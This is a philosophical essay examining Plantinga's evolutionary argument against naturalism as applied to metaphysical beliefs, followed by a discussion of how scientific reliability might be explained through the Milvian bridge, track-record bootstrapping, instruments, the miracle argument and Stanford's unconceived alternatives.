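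### From no effect on fitness to low reliability

If the truth of metaphysical beliefs never affected survival, selection did not directly favour accuracy or error about metaphysics. This removes one reason to expect reliability without giving a reason to expect unreliability. Selection never favoured reading as such, because writing is only a few thousand years old, yet people read accurately by using eyesight, memory and language. In *Darwinian Epistemology*, Brigham (2014) rejects on similar grounds the objection that evolution did not equip people to reach true beliefs on matters with no adaptive value, arguing that evolution supplied abilities that people can extend through practice.

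A defender needs a further assumption to get from no information to a low probability. One of Plantinga's assumptions is that each belief is as likely to be false as true. Suppose a person has 100 metaphysical beliefs, each with an even chance of being true independently of the others. The probability that at least 75 are true is then less than one in a million, so her faculties are almost certainly unreliable by the three-quarters standard.

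The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that all 100 beliefs come from one way of thinking, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, each belief has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is bad, a 10% chance. Each belief considered alone still has a probability of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

But the probability that at least 75 are true is now about one half. Metaphysical beliefs are probably closer to the second case, since a person who reasons badly about God is likely to reason badly about free will too. Ignorance about each belief therefore doesn't show that P(R/N&E) is low.

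Crisp's claim that the probability is inscrutable avoids this problem, and it may be enough for a defeater. Plantinga's explorer has no idea how reliable the radio-like device is, and that alone is reason for her to stop believing it. But doubt that comes from ignorance is easier to remove than doubt that comes from evidence of error. If the explorer checked a few of the device's statements and found them correct, she would have some reason to trust it again.

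Blondé tries to provide positive evidence that metaphysical thinking is unreliable. He suggests that selection would have suppressed it because it used up scarce energy, impressed nobody since nobody could check it, and could lead to paranoia, such as the belief that one is constantly being watched and judged. The last suggestion fits badly with the popularity of religion, since many people believe that a god watches and judges them without suffering for it. The other two would at most explain why people find metaphysics difficult or dull. They don't imply that those who work hard at it get it wrong.

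He also points to disagreement among naturalists over problems he considers simple, such as the Sleeping Beauty problem. In it, researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, giving her a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers answer one third and others one half. Blondé holds that logic requires one third, because a woman who bets at every waking does best by assuming it, and he accuses those who disagree of rejecting logic. But if she could place only one bet per experiment, even odds would be fair. The dispute is partly about which bets reveal a person's confidence, so it is poor evidence that people cannot follow an argument.

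The example also does not fit Blondé's own definition of metaphysical beliefs, which are about whether non-natural entities exist. He concedes that another of his examples, the hypothesis that there are many universes, is a grey area. His evidence suggests that people disagree when observation cannot settle a question. Blondé says that these disagreements exist whether or not naturalism is true, so they cannot show that naturalism causes them.

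If the first premise rests on fitness alone, it may also cover too much. A commenter named Brandon objected to Wilkins that primates survive well without believing that the Andromeda galaxy is 2.6 million light-years away. The truth of that belief made no more difference to our ancestors than the truth of naturalism. Wilkins answered that science has its own selection process, which keeps the beliefs that succeed in scientific work. If he is right, a belief is not suspect merely because it doesn't affect fitness, provided something else can correct it. A defender who wants to doubt metaphysics and keep astronomy must therefore say that metaphysical beliefs lack feedback of any kind. That is a claim about metaphysics, and its truth does not depend on whether naturalism is correct.

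### Whether theism escapes

If metaphysical beliefs are doubtful because nothing corrects them, belief in God appears to be doubtful for the same reason as naturalism. Wallis argues that the scepticism Plantinga describes applies to theists as much as to naturalists, unless we already have reason to think that theism is true. Wilkins (2012) goes further in *Plantinga’s EAAN*. He says that a belief about the environment, such as the belief that a plant is poisonous, increases fitness when it is true, but a religious belief does so only when other people share it. He concludes that Darwin's doubt supports an evolutionary argument against supernaturalism.

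Plantinga replies that combining theism with evolution raises no similar problem, because God could have guided the process. Traditional theists believe that God is the supreme knower and made human beings in his image, which includes giving them some of his capacity for knowledge. The theist's beliefs therefore give her no reason to distrust the faculties that produced them. The naturalist has no comparable explanation, since on her view nobody intended human beings to understand metaphysics.

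Wilkins calls this special pleading and says that evolution works the same way whether or not God exists. That is true if the theist agrees that evolution was unguided. He goes too far when he says Plantinga must reject evolutionary biology, because biologists can explain the history of life by mutation and selection without settling whether God arranged the mutations.

The reply shows that the theist's position is consistent, but consistency is easy to obtain. A sect could believe that water from a certain well makes people reliable about metaphysics, and that all its members have drunk it. Like the theist's beliefs, theirs would give them no reason to distrust their own metaphysics, but nobody else would have reason to trust it. The contrast with naturalism helps the theist only if she has support for theism that does not depend on the faculty in doubt.

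The difficulty is clearest for someone who has not made up her mind. Let T stand for theism, and suppose for simplicity that N and T are the only possibilities and that she accepts evolution. Her confidence in R should then be

P(R) = P(N) × P(R/N) + P(T) × P(R/T).

If P(R/N) is 0.1, P(R/T) is 0.9 and the agnostic gives N and T equal probability, her probability for R is 0.5. A convinced theist who gives T a probability of 0.95 gets 0.86. The agnostic could reach that figure by becoming more confident of theism, but she would have to rely on her judgement about metaphysics, which she is unsure of. A theist can reply that her belief in God comes from a separate ability that God gave people for knowing him, not from metaphysical reasoning. If God exists, that would explain how the theist knows it, but it doesn't help the agnostic find out whether he exists.

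It is also uncertain whether theism makes reliable metaphysics probable. *Plantinga and the weak EAAN* argues that psychology and the history of philosophy show people to be unreliable in this area, and that this evidence remains whether or not Plantinga's argument works. Suppose that theism alone makes reliability 0.9 probable, and that the disagreement we observe is ten times more likely if people are unreliable than if they are reliable. Given theism and the disagreement, the probability of reliability is

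0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10) ≈ 0.47.

The same evidence would lower the agnostic's figure from 0.5 to about 0.09. The theist is still better off, but she can no longer assume that her metaphysics is reliable. She could say that God wanted people to know him and did not care whether they understood universals or free will. But people disagree about God at least as much as about universals, so she would still have to explain why knowledge of God is so unevenly spread. Theism still gives a reason to expect some metaphysical knowledge and naturalism doesn't, but this limited difference isn't enough to show that the theist can trust her metaphysics and the naturalist cannot.

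### From doubtful faculties to defeated beliefs

The second premise is that someone who finds the first convincing has a defeater for R. The philosopher Michael Bergmann objected to the same step in the general argument. McNabb reports that Bergmann thinks a naturalist may have evidence for R that does not consist of other beliefs, and that this evidence may be strong enough to make it rational for her to trust her faculties despite a low P(R/N&E). McNabb replies that new information can still undermine this trust. For example, a person who thinks she sees a swan on a pond should change her mind if a closer look shows that it is a replica.

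Bergmann's objection is much weaker when R concerns metaphysics. Most people find it almost impossible to doubt that their eyes generally show them what is there, but few are as sure that they can tell which metaphysical theories are true.

In an earlier post, *Some Objections to Plantinga's EAAN*, Streitfeld also objects that the argument needs a hidden premise, that nobody can rationally hold a metaphysical belief while she has an undefeated defeater for it. He rejects the premise because every interesting philosophical view faces objections, and he quotes Plantinga's 1974 remark that accepting only the incontestable "promises security but little else". But he confuses defeaters with objections. A philosopher can rationally hold a view that others dispute, whereas a defeater is by definition a reason that makes it irrational to keep believing. The hidden premise therefore doesn't weaken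 the argument, and the question is whether the naturalist has a defeater.

The third premise extends a claim about the faculty to each belief it produces, but the claim about each belief does not automatically follow. Suppose a person has 100 metaphysical beliefs. She reached 20 by a careful method that is right 90% of the time, and the other 80 by habits of thought that are right 25% of the time. About 38 of her beliefs are true, so she is unreliable overall. But if she knows which beliefs came from the careful method, the overall figure gives her no reason to abandon those 20. A naturalist who wants to use this reply needs evidence that she reached her naturalism by a similarly reliable method, and her confidence in naturalism is not such evidence.

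### Whether the argument relies on what it doubts

The argument's premises are themselves products of abstract thought. Whether a low probability gives someone a defeater is an epistemological question, and our ancestors did not need to answer it correctly to survive. If the first premise holds for all philosophical beliefs, as in Plantinga's weaker form of the argument, a naturalist who accepts it also has reason to doubt the second and third premises. *Plantinga and the weak EAAN* says that Plantinga is as likely as anyone to be wrong about his metaphysical and philosophical arguments, including this one.

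The reason for doubting metaphysics was that its truth did not affect fitness and that nothing corrects its errors, and much of epistemology has the same problem. A defender therefore cannot protect the premises just by saying that they belong to epistemology and that R, in the 2012 statement, covers only metaphysics.

A theist can use the argument without this problem if she does not doubt her own philosophical abilities. She needs only to show that the naturalist's beliefs conflict, as a lawyer can show that a witness has contradicted himself without believing anything he says. The result is unstable for the naturalist. If she trusts the argument, she should doubt the judgement that led her to trust it, and she then has less reason to think that her naturalism is defeated. This does not restore her naturalism, because if she cannot trust her philosophical judgement, she has no better reason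 to trust it about God. The sensible response is to hold both naturalism and the argument with less confidence, which is a weaker conclusion than Plantinga's.

Blondé notes that a self-defeating belief can still be rational. His example is John, who has a theory that he is not smart. If the theory is true, John is a poor judge of theories, including this one. But he may have good reason to believe it if, for instance, he has seen his test results, because reading a score takes little intelligence. Naturalism could likewise be rational if the evidence for it did not depend on skill at metaphysics.

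### Whether naturalism is a metaphysical belief

Streitfeld thinks the first and fourth premises cannot both be true. He argues that if metaphysical beliefs are too far removed from practical life for selection to affect their accuracy, then naturalism is not one of them, because naturalists treat it as a practical outlook that grew out of science. But if Plantinga defines "metaphysical" broadly enough to include naturalism, the category will include some practical beliefs, and the first premise will be false.

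Plantinga replied by email that N&E is metaphysical because belief in unguided evolution entails rejecting a divine creator who made humanity in his image. Streitfeld takes this to rely on the principle that any view which entails the rejection of a metaphysical view is metaphysical. That principle is false. Some ancient philosophers held the metaphysical view that nothing moves. The belief that a cart is rolling towards me entails that they were wrong, but it is clearly a practical belief.

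Plantinga's definition of naturalism supports the premise better, because it rules out angels, demons and anything else supernatural as well as God. Observation can count against some supernatural beings, such as a god who is supposed to cure everyone who prays to him. But no observation could count against a god who never does anything that people could detect. Plantinga's naturalism denies that either kind exists, so it is partly an empirical generalisation and partly a claim that no observation could test.

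Brandon's other objection to Wilkins shows how closely the two parts can be mixed. He imagines someone who sees a lion and believes it is the Great God Jabango, who will send her to the underworld if he catches her. She runs just as fast as someone who sees only a lion. Wilkins replies that a belief includes the inferences a person draws from it. If she expects Jabango to like honey and flowers and to stop when she prays, she will soon discover her mistake. If she expects him to behave exactly like a lion, Wilkins says, "Jabango" is only another name for a lion. This reply seems too quick, because she may also believe the animal is divine. That belief has no consequences she could observe, and it is the kind the restricted argument concerns.

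Many self-described naturalists do not hold the view Plantinga defines. Wilkins says his naturalism is about what people can know, and that he does not rule out the possibility of God. Streitfeld calls himself a "negative naturalist", who rejects claims about the supernatural without making a claim of his own about reality. He reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a well-known critic of religion, confirmed by email that his disbelief in a creator is of this kind.

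| View | What it claims | Does the fourth premise apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Plantinga's naturalism | Nothing supernatural exists | Yes, at least to the part that no observation could test |
| Wilkins's naturalism | People can know only what they learn by natural means | Probably not, but it is still a philosophical claim |
| Streitfeld's negative naturalism | Claims about the supernatural deserve no belief | No, if it makes no claim about what exists |

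Wilkins describes his version as empirical, but it goes beyond the evidence. People can observe that natural methods produce knowledge, but not that they are the only methods that do. Streitfeld has a similar difficulty, because he also describes naturalism as the view that scientific methods could in theory discover all causes, which is a sweeping claim about reality. To escape the fourth premise, he has to give up that claim and keep only his refusal to believe.

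The restricted argument supports that refusal. Nick Matzke, commenting on Wilkins's post, observed that anyone who is agnostic about whether God exists is equally agnostic about whether God does not exist. If naturalists retreat to this agnosticism, Plantinga has not refuted them, but they no longer hold the view he attacked.

### Using practical and scientific beliefs to restore trust

A naturalist who wants to keep the stronger view may try to support it with the beliefs that the restricted argument does not call into doubt. Plantinga could rule this out in the general argument, because any test of her faculties would have used the faculties in doubt. Under the restricted argument, she can still trust her senses and her everyday reasoning. The question is whether they can give her any evidence about naturalism.

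McNabb says that they cannot. People interpret scientific evidence through intuitions, background beliefs and moral values, and selection could have shaped all of these differently. He cites the argument that evil is evidence against God, which requires judging what counts as evil and what reasons God might have for permitting it. Crisp has argued that unguided evolution would probably have left people unable to judge such reasons accurately. McNabb compares the naturalist to a man who discovers that he has taken a pill that usually makes people's cognitive faculties unreliable. The man can run experiments on himself, but he has no reason to trust the results.

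The comparison suits the general argument better than the restricted one, because the pill threatens all of the man's faculties, while the restricted argument leaves many of the naturalist's intact. She is more like a man whose pill may have damaged only his colour vision. He cannot check his colour vision by looking harder, but he can read the labels on tins of paint and compare them with what he sees. If McNabb thinks that selection has distorted even our ability to read labels, he has returned to the general argument and given up the concession that made the restricted one attractive.

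The question is then whether naturalism has consequences that people can check. The argument from evil depends on judgements that McNabb and Crisp have some reason to doubt, but other evidence does not rely on them. Matzke points out that many reports of supernatural events have turned out to be mistakes, frauds or legends, and that looking for natural explanations has worked very well. People can discover a fraud, such as a hidden wire at a séance, without any skill in metaphysics.

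Such discoveries support the generalisation that supernatural explanations fail when people investigate them, but not the further claim that nothing supernatural exists, because no investigation could have found a being that leaves no traces. The blog post on Crisp suggests that naturalism needs little abstract thought, since it only requires people to believe in what they see and not in what they don't. But that rule would have kept people from believing in bacteria before there were microscopes, and people can decline to believe in unseen things without believing that there are none.

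To reach the stronger conclusion, the naturalist needs a principle such as "we should deny the existence of anything for which we have no evidence". *Plantinga and the weak EAAN* similarly says that a minimal view of what exists is more likely to be right. Scientists often prefer simpler theories and can sometimes find out later whether that preference was justified. But no later observation could show whether we were right to reject a god who leaves no traces. The naturalist can therefore use science to defend her rejection of gods and spirits whose actions people could detect, provided science is reliable on subjects our ancestors never had to think about.

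## Two accounts of how science could be reliable

Our ancestors' survival did not depend on knowing the age of the Earth or the structure of matter, so if scientists are mostly right about these things, something other than direct selection must explain it. One possible explanation is that science relies on everyday abilities that selection made reliable. Another is that scientists make their methods reliable by checking them.

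### The indirect Milvian bridge

Wilkins and Griffiths think that science inherits its reliability from our evolved faculties. Their Milvian bridge links true belief to evolutionary success. It exists for a subject when the success of beliefs about that subject depends closely enough on the facts to make it reasonable to accept and act on what our evolved faculties produce. Beliefs about cliffs and food meet this condition, but the ability to do calculus and beliefs about quantum particles do not. Selection favoured our faculties because they tracked truth in the human *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular species perceives it.

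Wilkins and Griffiths therefore build an indirect bridge through scientists' methods. Selection gives people reason to trust common sense, and they can use common sense to judge how scientists reach their conclusions. For example, a person needs no pharmacology to understand that a doctor testing a drug should not know which patients are taking it, because if she knows, she may see the improvement she hopes for. Everyday experience of wishful thinking thus supports the use of blind trials, and a blind trial supports a belief about a chemical our ancestors never encountered. People can also use their faculties "to debug themselves", as when someone uses a ruler to check two equal lines that look unequal.

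The American philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar progression in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds". To learn from experience, a creature must treat some things as more alike than others. A child who burns her finger on a candle has to expect the next flame to burn her, not the next yellow object. Quine held that the earliest standards of similarity must be inborn, since nobody could begin to learn without them. He attributed their success to natural selection, since creatures that regularly drew the wrong lessons tended to die before reproducing.

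These inborn standards give great weight to colour, which helps people find food but has little place in physics. Quine argued that people revise the standards by trial and error and keep the new groupings that lead to better predictions. Zoologists, for example, group the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo, although it looks much more like an ordinary mouse. Some branches of science eventually stop relying on general likeness. Chemists can explain why sugar and salt both dissolve in water by describing their structure, without judging how alike the two substances are.

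Quine's account explains how people can start with inherited abilities and reach conclusions that contradict what those abilities first led them to believe. In this account, people revise their standards when their predictions fail, so much of the reliability of the revised standards comes from those failures rather than from inheritance.

The indirect bridge also makes it harder to use evolution against scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, even about things nobody can observe. Golemon and Graber (2021), in *On the Difficulty of the Evolutionary Debunking of Scientific Realism*, defend a dilemma for critics who try this. Doubts that are too broad are implausible on evolutionary grounds, while doubts that are too narrow do not seriously challenge scientific realism. Doubting eyesight would be too broad, for example, and doubting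 only our sense of our own talents would be too narrow. The critic needs a reason to doubt scientific theories that does not also apply to the observations and simple inferences behind them.

### Whether support passes from one domain to another

Vlerick and Broadbent, in *Evolution and Epistemic Justification*, offer such a reason. They agree that evolution does not make all our beliefs doubtful, but they point out that this leaves the reliability of any particular group of beliefs open. They set out the attempt to extend trust from common sense to science roughly as follows:

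1. Our faculties track the truth about everyday matters.
2. Faculties that track the truth about everyday matters also track it about scientific matters.
3. These faculties produce our scientific beliefs.
4. Therefore, our scientific beliefs track the truth.

Vlerick and Broadbent reject the second premise and call the mistake domain-switching. Success in one domain would be good evidence of success in another if there were strong logical links between the two, but Vlerick and Broadbent think the links between common sense and science are weak. Untaught ideas about motion work well where friction slows everything down, but they contradict Newton's laws. Vlerick and Broadbent conclude that everyday thinking is more often an obstacle that scientists have to overcome. They also cite the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, who used evolution both to defend core common-sense beliefs and to cast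 doubt on more complex ones.

The best reply is that Wilkins and Griffiths don't need the second premise. They can agree that skill at judging where a stone will land does not make anyone good at particle physics. They claim only that people can use everyday abilities to judge scientific methods, and those abilities are much more closely linked to judging methods than to particle physics. Every experiment ends in something a person can observe, such as the position of a pointer or the colour of a strip of paper, and a physicist who misreads a dial makes the same kind of error as a hunter who misjudges the position of a branch.

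However, this reply doesn't show how much of our reliability in reading a dial carries over to the theories we infer from it. Suppose a scientific conclusion depends on ten steps, and common sense judges each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. All ten will be correct with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If scientists have checks that catch four out of five errors at each step, each step is 99% reliable and the probability rises to about 0.90. In long chains of reasoning, the quality of the checks can therefore matter more than the initial reliability of common sense.

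A bad argument can also meet the standards of common sense. People who denied that the Earth rotates used to argue that if it did, a stone dropped from a tower would land behind the tower. Since the stone lands at the foot of the tower, they concluded that the Earth stands still. Their observation was accurate and their reasoning seemed sensible, but they had not realised that the stone shares the Earth's motion when it begins to fall. Checking the argument more carefully by the same standards would not have exposed the mistake. It took a new theory of motion, which succeeded in other cases, to show that the standards were wrong.

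### Kyriacou's criticism of the bridge

Vlerick and Broadbent object to the extension to science, but Kyriacou, in *Evolutionary Debunking*, objects to the bridge itself. He argues that the principle fails its own test, because believing it cannot have helped anyone survive in the Pleistocene. This would be a serious problem if a belief needed a direct link to survival to be reasonable, and Kyriacou's restatement of the argument does treat any process without such a link as unreliable. But Wilkins and Griffiths defend quantum physics while admitting that it has no direct link, and they allow that independent reasons could support religious beliefs, so they can defend their principle by argument too.

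Kyriacou also objects that the principle concerns what it is reasonable to believe, which is a question about norms. Wilkins and Griffiths hold that evolution casts doubt on beliefs about objective moral norms, and Kyriacou sees no reason to exempt norms of belief from that doubt. He considers a reply based on the work of the philosopher Chris Heathwood, who suggests that a belief is reasonable if the evidence makes it likely to be true. On this view, we can investigate whether a belief is reasonable as we would any other matter of fact. Heathwood points out that it would sound confused to say "there is very probably a table in front of me, but it isn't reasonable for me to believe it".

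Kyriacou answers that people still have to decide what counts as evidence and how much weight it deserves. In a laboratory where psychologists study illusions, what looks like a table might be a hologram, so seeing one is weaker evidence than usual that a table is there. This example does not weaken the reply Kyriacou is answering much, since people can find out how often psychologists in such laboratories use holograms. Investigation can't settle why anyone should follow the evidence at all, but that question arises for every argument, including Kyriacou's.

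He makes a stronger point when he asks what common sense includes. If it means whatever ordinary people think they know, it includes many beliefs about gods and moral duties. Wilkins and Griffiths could limit it to beliefs that guide everyday action, but that would still include religious beliefs in the many communities where people plan their days around prayer. A belief about a cliff differs from a belief about a god because a mistake about the cliff has consequences that nobody can overlook.

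Kyriacou raises a further problem by arguing that scientists and philosophers use broadly the same method, since both look for the theory that best explains what they know. If the indirect bridge supports scientific theories, it should also support the best philosophical theories, including some about God and morality. *Is the spell broken?* makes the related point that most religious concepts, like scientific ones, have been gradually refined within a culture over a long time.

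Wilkins and Griffiths need a difference between these processes. A plausible one is that a religious idea can last because it comforts people or holds a community together, whereas an idea in chemistry is unlikely to last if the reactions it predicts don't take place. But if they rely on this difference, they give up much of the claim that science inherits its reliability from common sense, because they would be explaining that reliability by what happens when people test ideas.

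### Checking a method by its record

Vlerick and Broadbent's own account centres on these tests. They begin by assuming, provisionally, that human faculties are reasonably reliable, because nobody could justify anything without that assumption. They then propose testing each faculty separately in each domain where people use it. They call this "Humean bootstrapping", after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who recognised that people cannot help relying on certain methods.

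The proposal seems circular, since people must use their faculties to test them. Vlerick and Broadbent take their answer from Lipton's *Tracking Track Records* (2000). Lipton was writing about induction, which means drawing conclusions that go beyond the evidence, such as expecting the future to resemble the past. Hume had argued that nobody can justify induction by pointing out that it has worked so far, because expecting it to keep working is itself an induction.

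Lipton observes that people assess such methods all the time. They decide whether to believe a witness by asking how often he has been right, and they calibrate instruments before relying on them. A meteorologist once told Lipton that "persistence forecasting", or predicting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's, still compared well with much more sophisticated methods. Forecasters could have learned this only by comparing predictions with the weather that followed, and any of the methods could have done badly in that comparison.

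Lipton says that in a good inference of this kind, "if the conclusion had not been true, you would have noticed". For example, doctors can infer measles from certain spots inside the mouth because a patient without measles would not have them. Evidence gives a conclusion little support if it would have been the same whether or not the conclusion was true.

Checking a thermometer's accuracy shows how a method can pass or fail this test. Suppose its owner consults only a notebook of its past readings. She will find no errors, however bad the thermometer is. Lipton calls this self-certification. If she compares it with independent thermometers instead, a fault will probably show up as a disagreement.

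The difference between the two procedures is easy to calculate. Let A be the hypothesis that the thermometer is accurate and C the result that the comparison reveals no error, and suppose that she begins by giving A a probability of 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, her new probability should be

P(A | C) = 0.5 × P(C | A) / (0.5 × P(C | A) + 0.5 × P(C | not A)).

With the notebook, C has a probability of 1 whether the thermometer is accurate or faulty, so the probability that it is accurate given C is still 0.5. With independent thermometers, suppose that C has a probability of 0.95 if hers is accurate and 0.1 if it is faulty. The probability that hers is accurate given C is then about 0.90.

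Vlerick and Broadbent argue that people can test their faculties in the same way. Psychologists have used ordinary perception and reasoning to discover that people make systematic mistakes about probability, so the faculties can fail such a test. Unlike the indirect bridge, bootstrapping does not require a method to stand up to common-sense scrutiny, so a method that strikes everyone as strange can earn trust through its results. But Vlerick and Broadbent only outline the project. They do not examine particular sciences to show that scientists would have noticed if their theories had been false, and the chance of noticing may vary a great deal from one science to another.

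### Instruments and institutions

The philosopher Paul Churchland used a similar idea against Plantinga in 2009. He argued that Plantinga wrongly assumes that only our native faculties could support the theory of evolution. Scientists also rely on artificial methods of developing and evaluating theories, which natural selection did not produce. DeStefano (2023), in *Plantinga's Innocent Assumption*, describes these as improved techniques of evaluation and artificial senses. For instance, nobody can perceive the order of chemical units in DNA, but biologists can read it with machines and use it to work out how species are related. They can then compare the result with the family trees that anatomists drew from bones.

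Segal and Plantinga (2010) reject the argument in *Response to Churchland*, saying that one premise is false, another has little to recommend it, and the conclusion entails Plantinga's own. Churchland's reply has an evident weakness against the general argument, since people design, build and read their instruments with the faculties they were born with. The reply is much stronger against the restricted argument, which leaves perception and everyday reasoning intact. DeStefano concludes that the reply protects belief in evolution, but treats whether it also protects naturalism as a separate question. The separation is sensible, because biologists can sequence DNA but nobody has an instrument that detects whether anything supernatural exists.

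Institutions can correct errors that instruments don't reveal. Lipton imagines assistants who know he favors the hypothesis that all ravens are black and so show him only black ones. His evidence would be worthless, even though it would look excellent. Editors who publish only successful experiments mislead their readers in much the same way. A rival laboratory helps guard against this because its members have no wish to protect the hypothesis.

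How much protection several instruments or laboratories provide depends on how independent they are. Suppose that each of three thermometers wrongly indicates frost 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong together in only

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

of cases. If a flaw in their common design makes all three go wrong together, they will be unanimous and wrong 10% of the time. Lipton describes a spacecraft with three identical computers, in which the system follows the two that agree whenever the third gives a different answer. This arrangement guards against a broken part but not against a mistake in a program that all three run.

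Scientists share an evolved mind much as those computers share a design. If a false assumption comes naturally to every human being, no amount of discussion is certain to expose it. The best protection is to measure the same thing in ways that depend on different physical processes. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared more than a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Some used the jiggling of tiny grains in water, while others used the blue of the sky or radioactive decay. The answers agreed fairly well, which would have been a strange coincidence if there were no molecules. A human bias is an unlikely explanation for this agreement, since it would have had to affect so many calculations in just the right way.

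### Whether the circle is harmless

Lipton distinguishes between two ways in which an argument can be circular. In the simpler one, a premise depends on the conclusion, as in "P, therefore P", and nobody can learn anything from the argument. In the other, only the rule of inference depends on the conclusion, as in the argument from the past success of induction. That argument won't persuade someone who refuses to use induction, but Lipton thinks it can still give the rest of us more reason for confidence, because induction's record might have been bad.

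Lipton acknowledges a difficulty with this test. If induction is unreliable, its past failures are no evidence about the future, so a bad record would not show that it will keep failing. Lipton answers that the test does not have to work equally well in both directions. It is enough that a bad record would have made people stop trusting induction, even if it gave them no reason to expect failure.

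Worrall (2000), in *Tracking track records, II*, argues that Lipton's endorsement of even the strongest arguments from past success is "remarkably weak", and he blames Lipton's reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that what matters for knowledge is whether a process in fact produces true beliefs. Lipton's defence is therefore conditional on the world being regular enough for past success to be a symptom of future success. If it is, the record is good evidence, but the record cannot show a doubter that the world is that regular.

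This weakness is tolerable for the question of evolved minds. Evolutionary theory itself depends on induction, so someone who doubts induction has no reason to believe that minds evolved. But neither bootstrapping nor Churchland's reply answers Plantinga's general argument, which casts doubt on the faculties that carry out the test.

Bootstrapping can also involve a form of domain-switching. An engineer who has checked a thermometer between 0 and 50 degrees Celsius should not assume that it works at 500. Likewise, theories that have passed many tests about observable things may still be wrong about unobservable ones. Vlerick and Broadbent's insistence on assessing reliability domain by domain therefore limits what a good record can show.

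### Predictive success as evidence of truth

Many realists believe that a good record of predictions can show more than this. Their "miracle argument" is that it would take a miracle for a theory to make many precise, varied and correct predictions without being at least roughly true. In their view, truth is the best explanation of such success, so we should infer that the theory is true.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen offered a different explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980), taking natural selection as his model. To explain why a mouse runs from a cat, he preferred to say that species that failed to cope with their enemies no longer exist, rather than that the mouse perceives that the cat is its enemy. Similarly, he explained the success of current scientific theories without appealing to their truth. Scientists abandon theories that make false predictions, so it is no surprise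 that the ones they still hold have been successful.

Realists can accept this explanation without giving up theirs. Lipton notes that scientists may have kept a theory because it was successful, and that the theory may also be true. He contrasts this with a case where a second explanation undermines the first. If my computer screen is blank, I may think the computer is broken until I notice that it is unplugged. The screen would then be blank whether or not the computer was broken. But the fact that scientists discard failed theories does not imply that a false theory would have made the same correct predictions.

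Van Fraassen's explanation also leaves open what about a surviving theory makes its predictions come true. In his own example, selection explains why the surviving mice are ones that run from cats, but running helps only because cats eat mice.

This question matters most for predictions that scientists test after they have accepted a theory. Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. On average, one of them will get all ten right by chance, and selection fully explains how we found that person. Her chance of also guessing the next twenty tosses correctly is less than one in a million. If she does, selection no longer explains her record, and we should look for another explanation, such as a trick coin. Theories that go on correctly predicting new kinds of results are like the person who gets all thirty tosses right.

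However, a theory's truth is not the only possible explanation of its success. Lipton points out that any successful theory has, in principle, many rivals that make the same successful predictions but contradict it on other matters. If one of these rivals were true, it would explain the predictions equally well. He still allows that the evidence may support some of these theories better than others, because scientists also judge theories by their content and by what they know about the world. The miracle argument leaves out this information, since it moves directly from success to truth. Lipton concludes that it adds nothing to the scientific evidence for a particular theory, whether that evidence is excellent or poor.

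The miracle argument also ignores how common true theories are in the first place. Suppose that 1% of the theories scientists might propose in some field are true, that true theories always pass a certain set of tests, and that 5% of false ones pass too. The probability that a theory that passes is true is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17.

Even if a false theory would very probably fail a test, most theories that pass can be false if nearly all the theories tested are false. Philosophers call ignoring this initial proportion the base-rate fallacy. Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, reports that critics have accused both the miracle argument and its main rival, the pessimistic induction, of this fallacy. The pessimistic induction infers that scientists will find present theories to be false, since they have found past ones to be false. Lipton's test needs care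 for the same reason. The fact that we would probably have noticed an error is strong evidence that there is none only if errors were not overwhelmingly likely to begin with.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

P. Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives the worry about rival theories a historical basis. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any other they can think of. This is a good method only if the true theory is among those they have considered. Stanford argues that this condition was often not met in the history of fundamental science, because scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence supported just as well.

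One of Stanford's examples is Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this view, features of the parent's body cause the corresponding features of the child. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Darwin's evidence was no worse than his rivals', but he could not compare his theory with an alternative he had not thought of.

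An unknown theory could be true and make the same predictions as the accepted one in every experiment so far, and scientists would not have noticed. This is a more serious problem for Lipton's test than van Fraassen's explanation. It also bears directly on evolved minds, because natural selection did not favor skill at imagining theories of matter in our ancestors. Instruments extend people's senses, but they don't ensure that someone will think of the right hypothesis.

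Realists have replied that science today differs from science in Darwin's time. Lipton warns against projecting past failure into the future when we know that something is changing. For example, he doesn't infer that his children will never learn what they don't know today. There are far more scientists now than in the nineteenth century, and they have searched many fields more thoroughly. Stanford has answered that modern funding and peer review may discourage scientists from exploring radical alternatives. Both claims are plausible, and which effect is stronger probably differs from field to field.

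Another reply is that parts of a theory may survive even when scientists replace the rest. Worrall defends structural realism, which holds that the equations of successful theories correctly describe the structure of the world, though the theories may be wrong about what the world contains. In the early nineteenth century the French physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects. He believed that light was a vibration in a material that filled all of space. No such material exists, but his equations can be derived from James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetism. A structural realist can say that Fresnel's success was no miracle, because he was right about the structure.

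Stanford objects that realists identify the reliable parts of a theory only after the theory has changed. Fresnel himself, for example, thought that light waves could not exist without a material to carry them. Structural realism does offer some guidance in advance, which is to trust equations more than pictures of what lies behind them. But equations also change, and this guidance is little help in sciences such as geology and biology, where many important results are not equations.

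Stanford's problem is also much less serious for some scientific claims than for others. Physicians once had no idea that blood circulates, but it would be very odd to worry now that an unimagined alternative fits the evidence equally well, because many kinds of observation depend on circulation and surgeons see its effects every day. The problem is most serious where scientists infer what exists from a single body of evidence and have no other access to it.

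### Which parts of science each account covers

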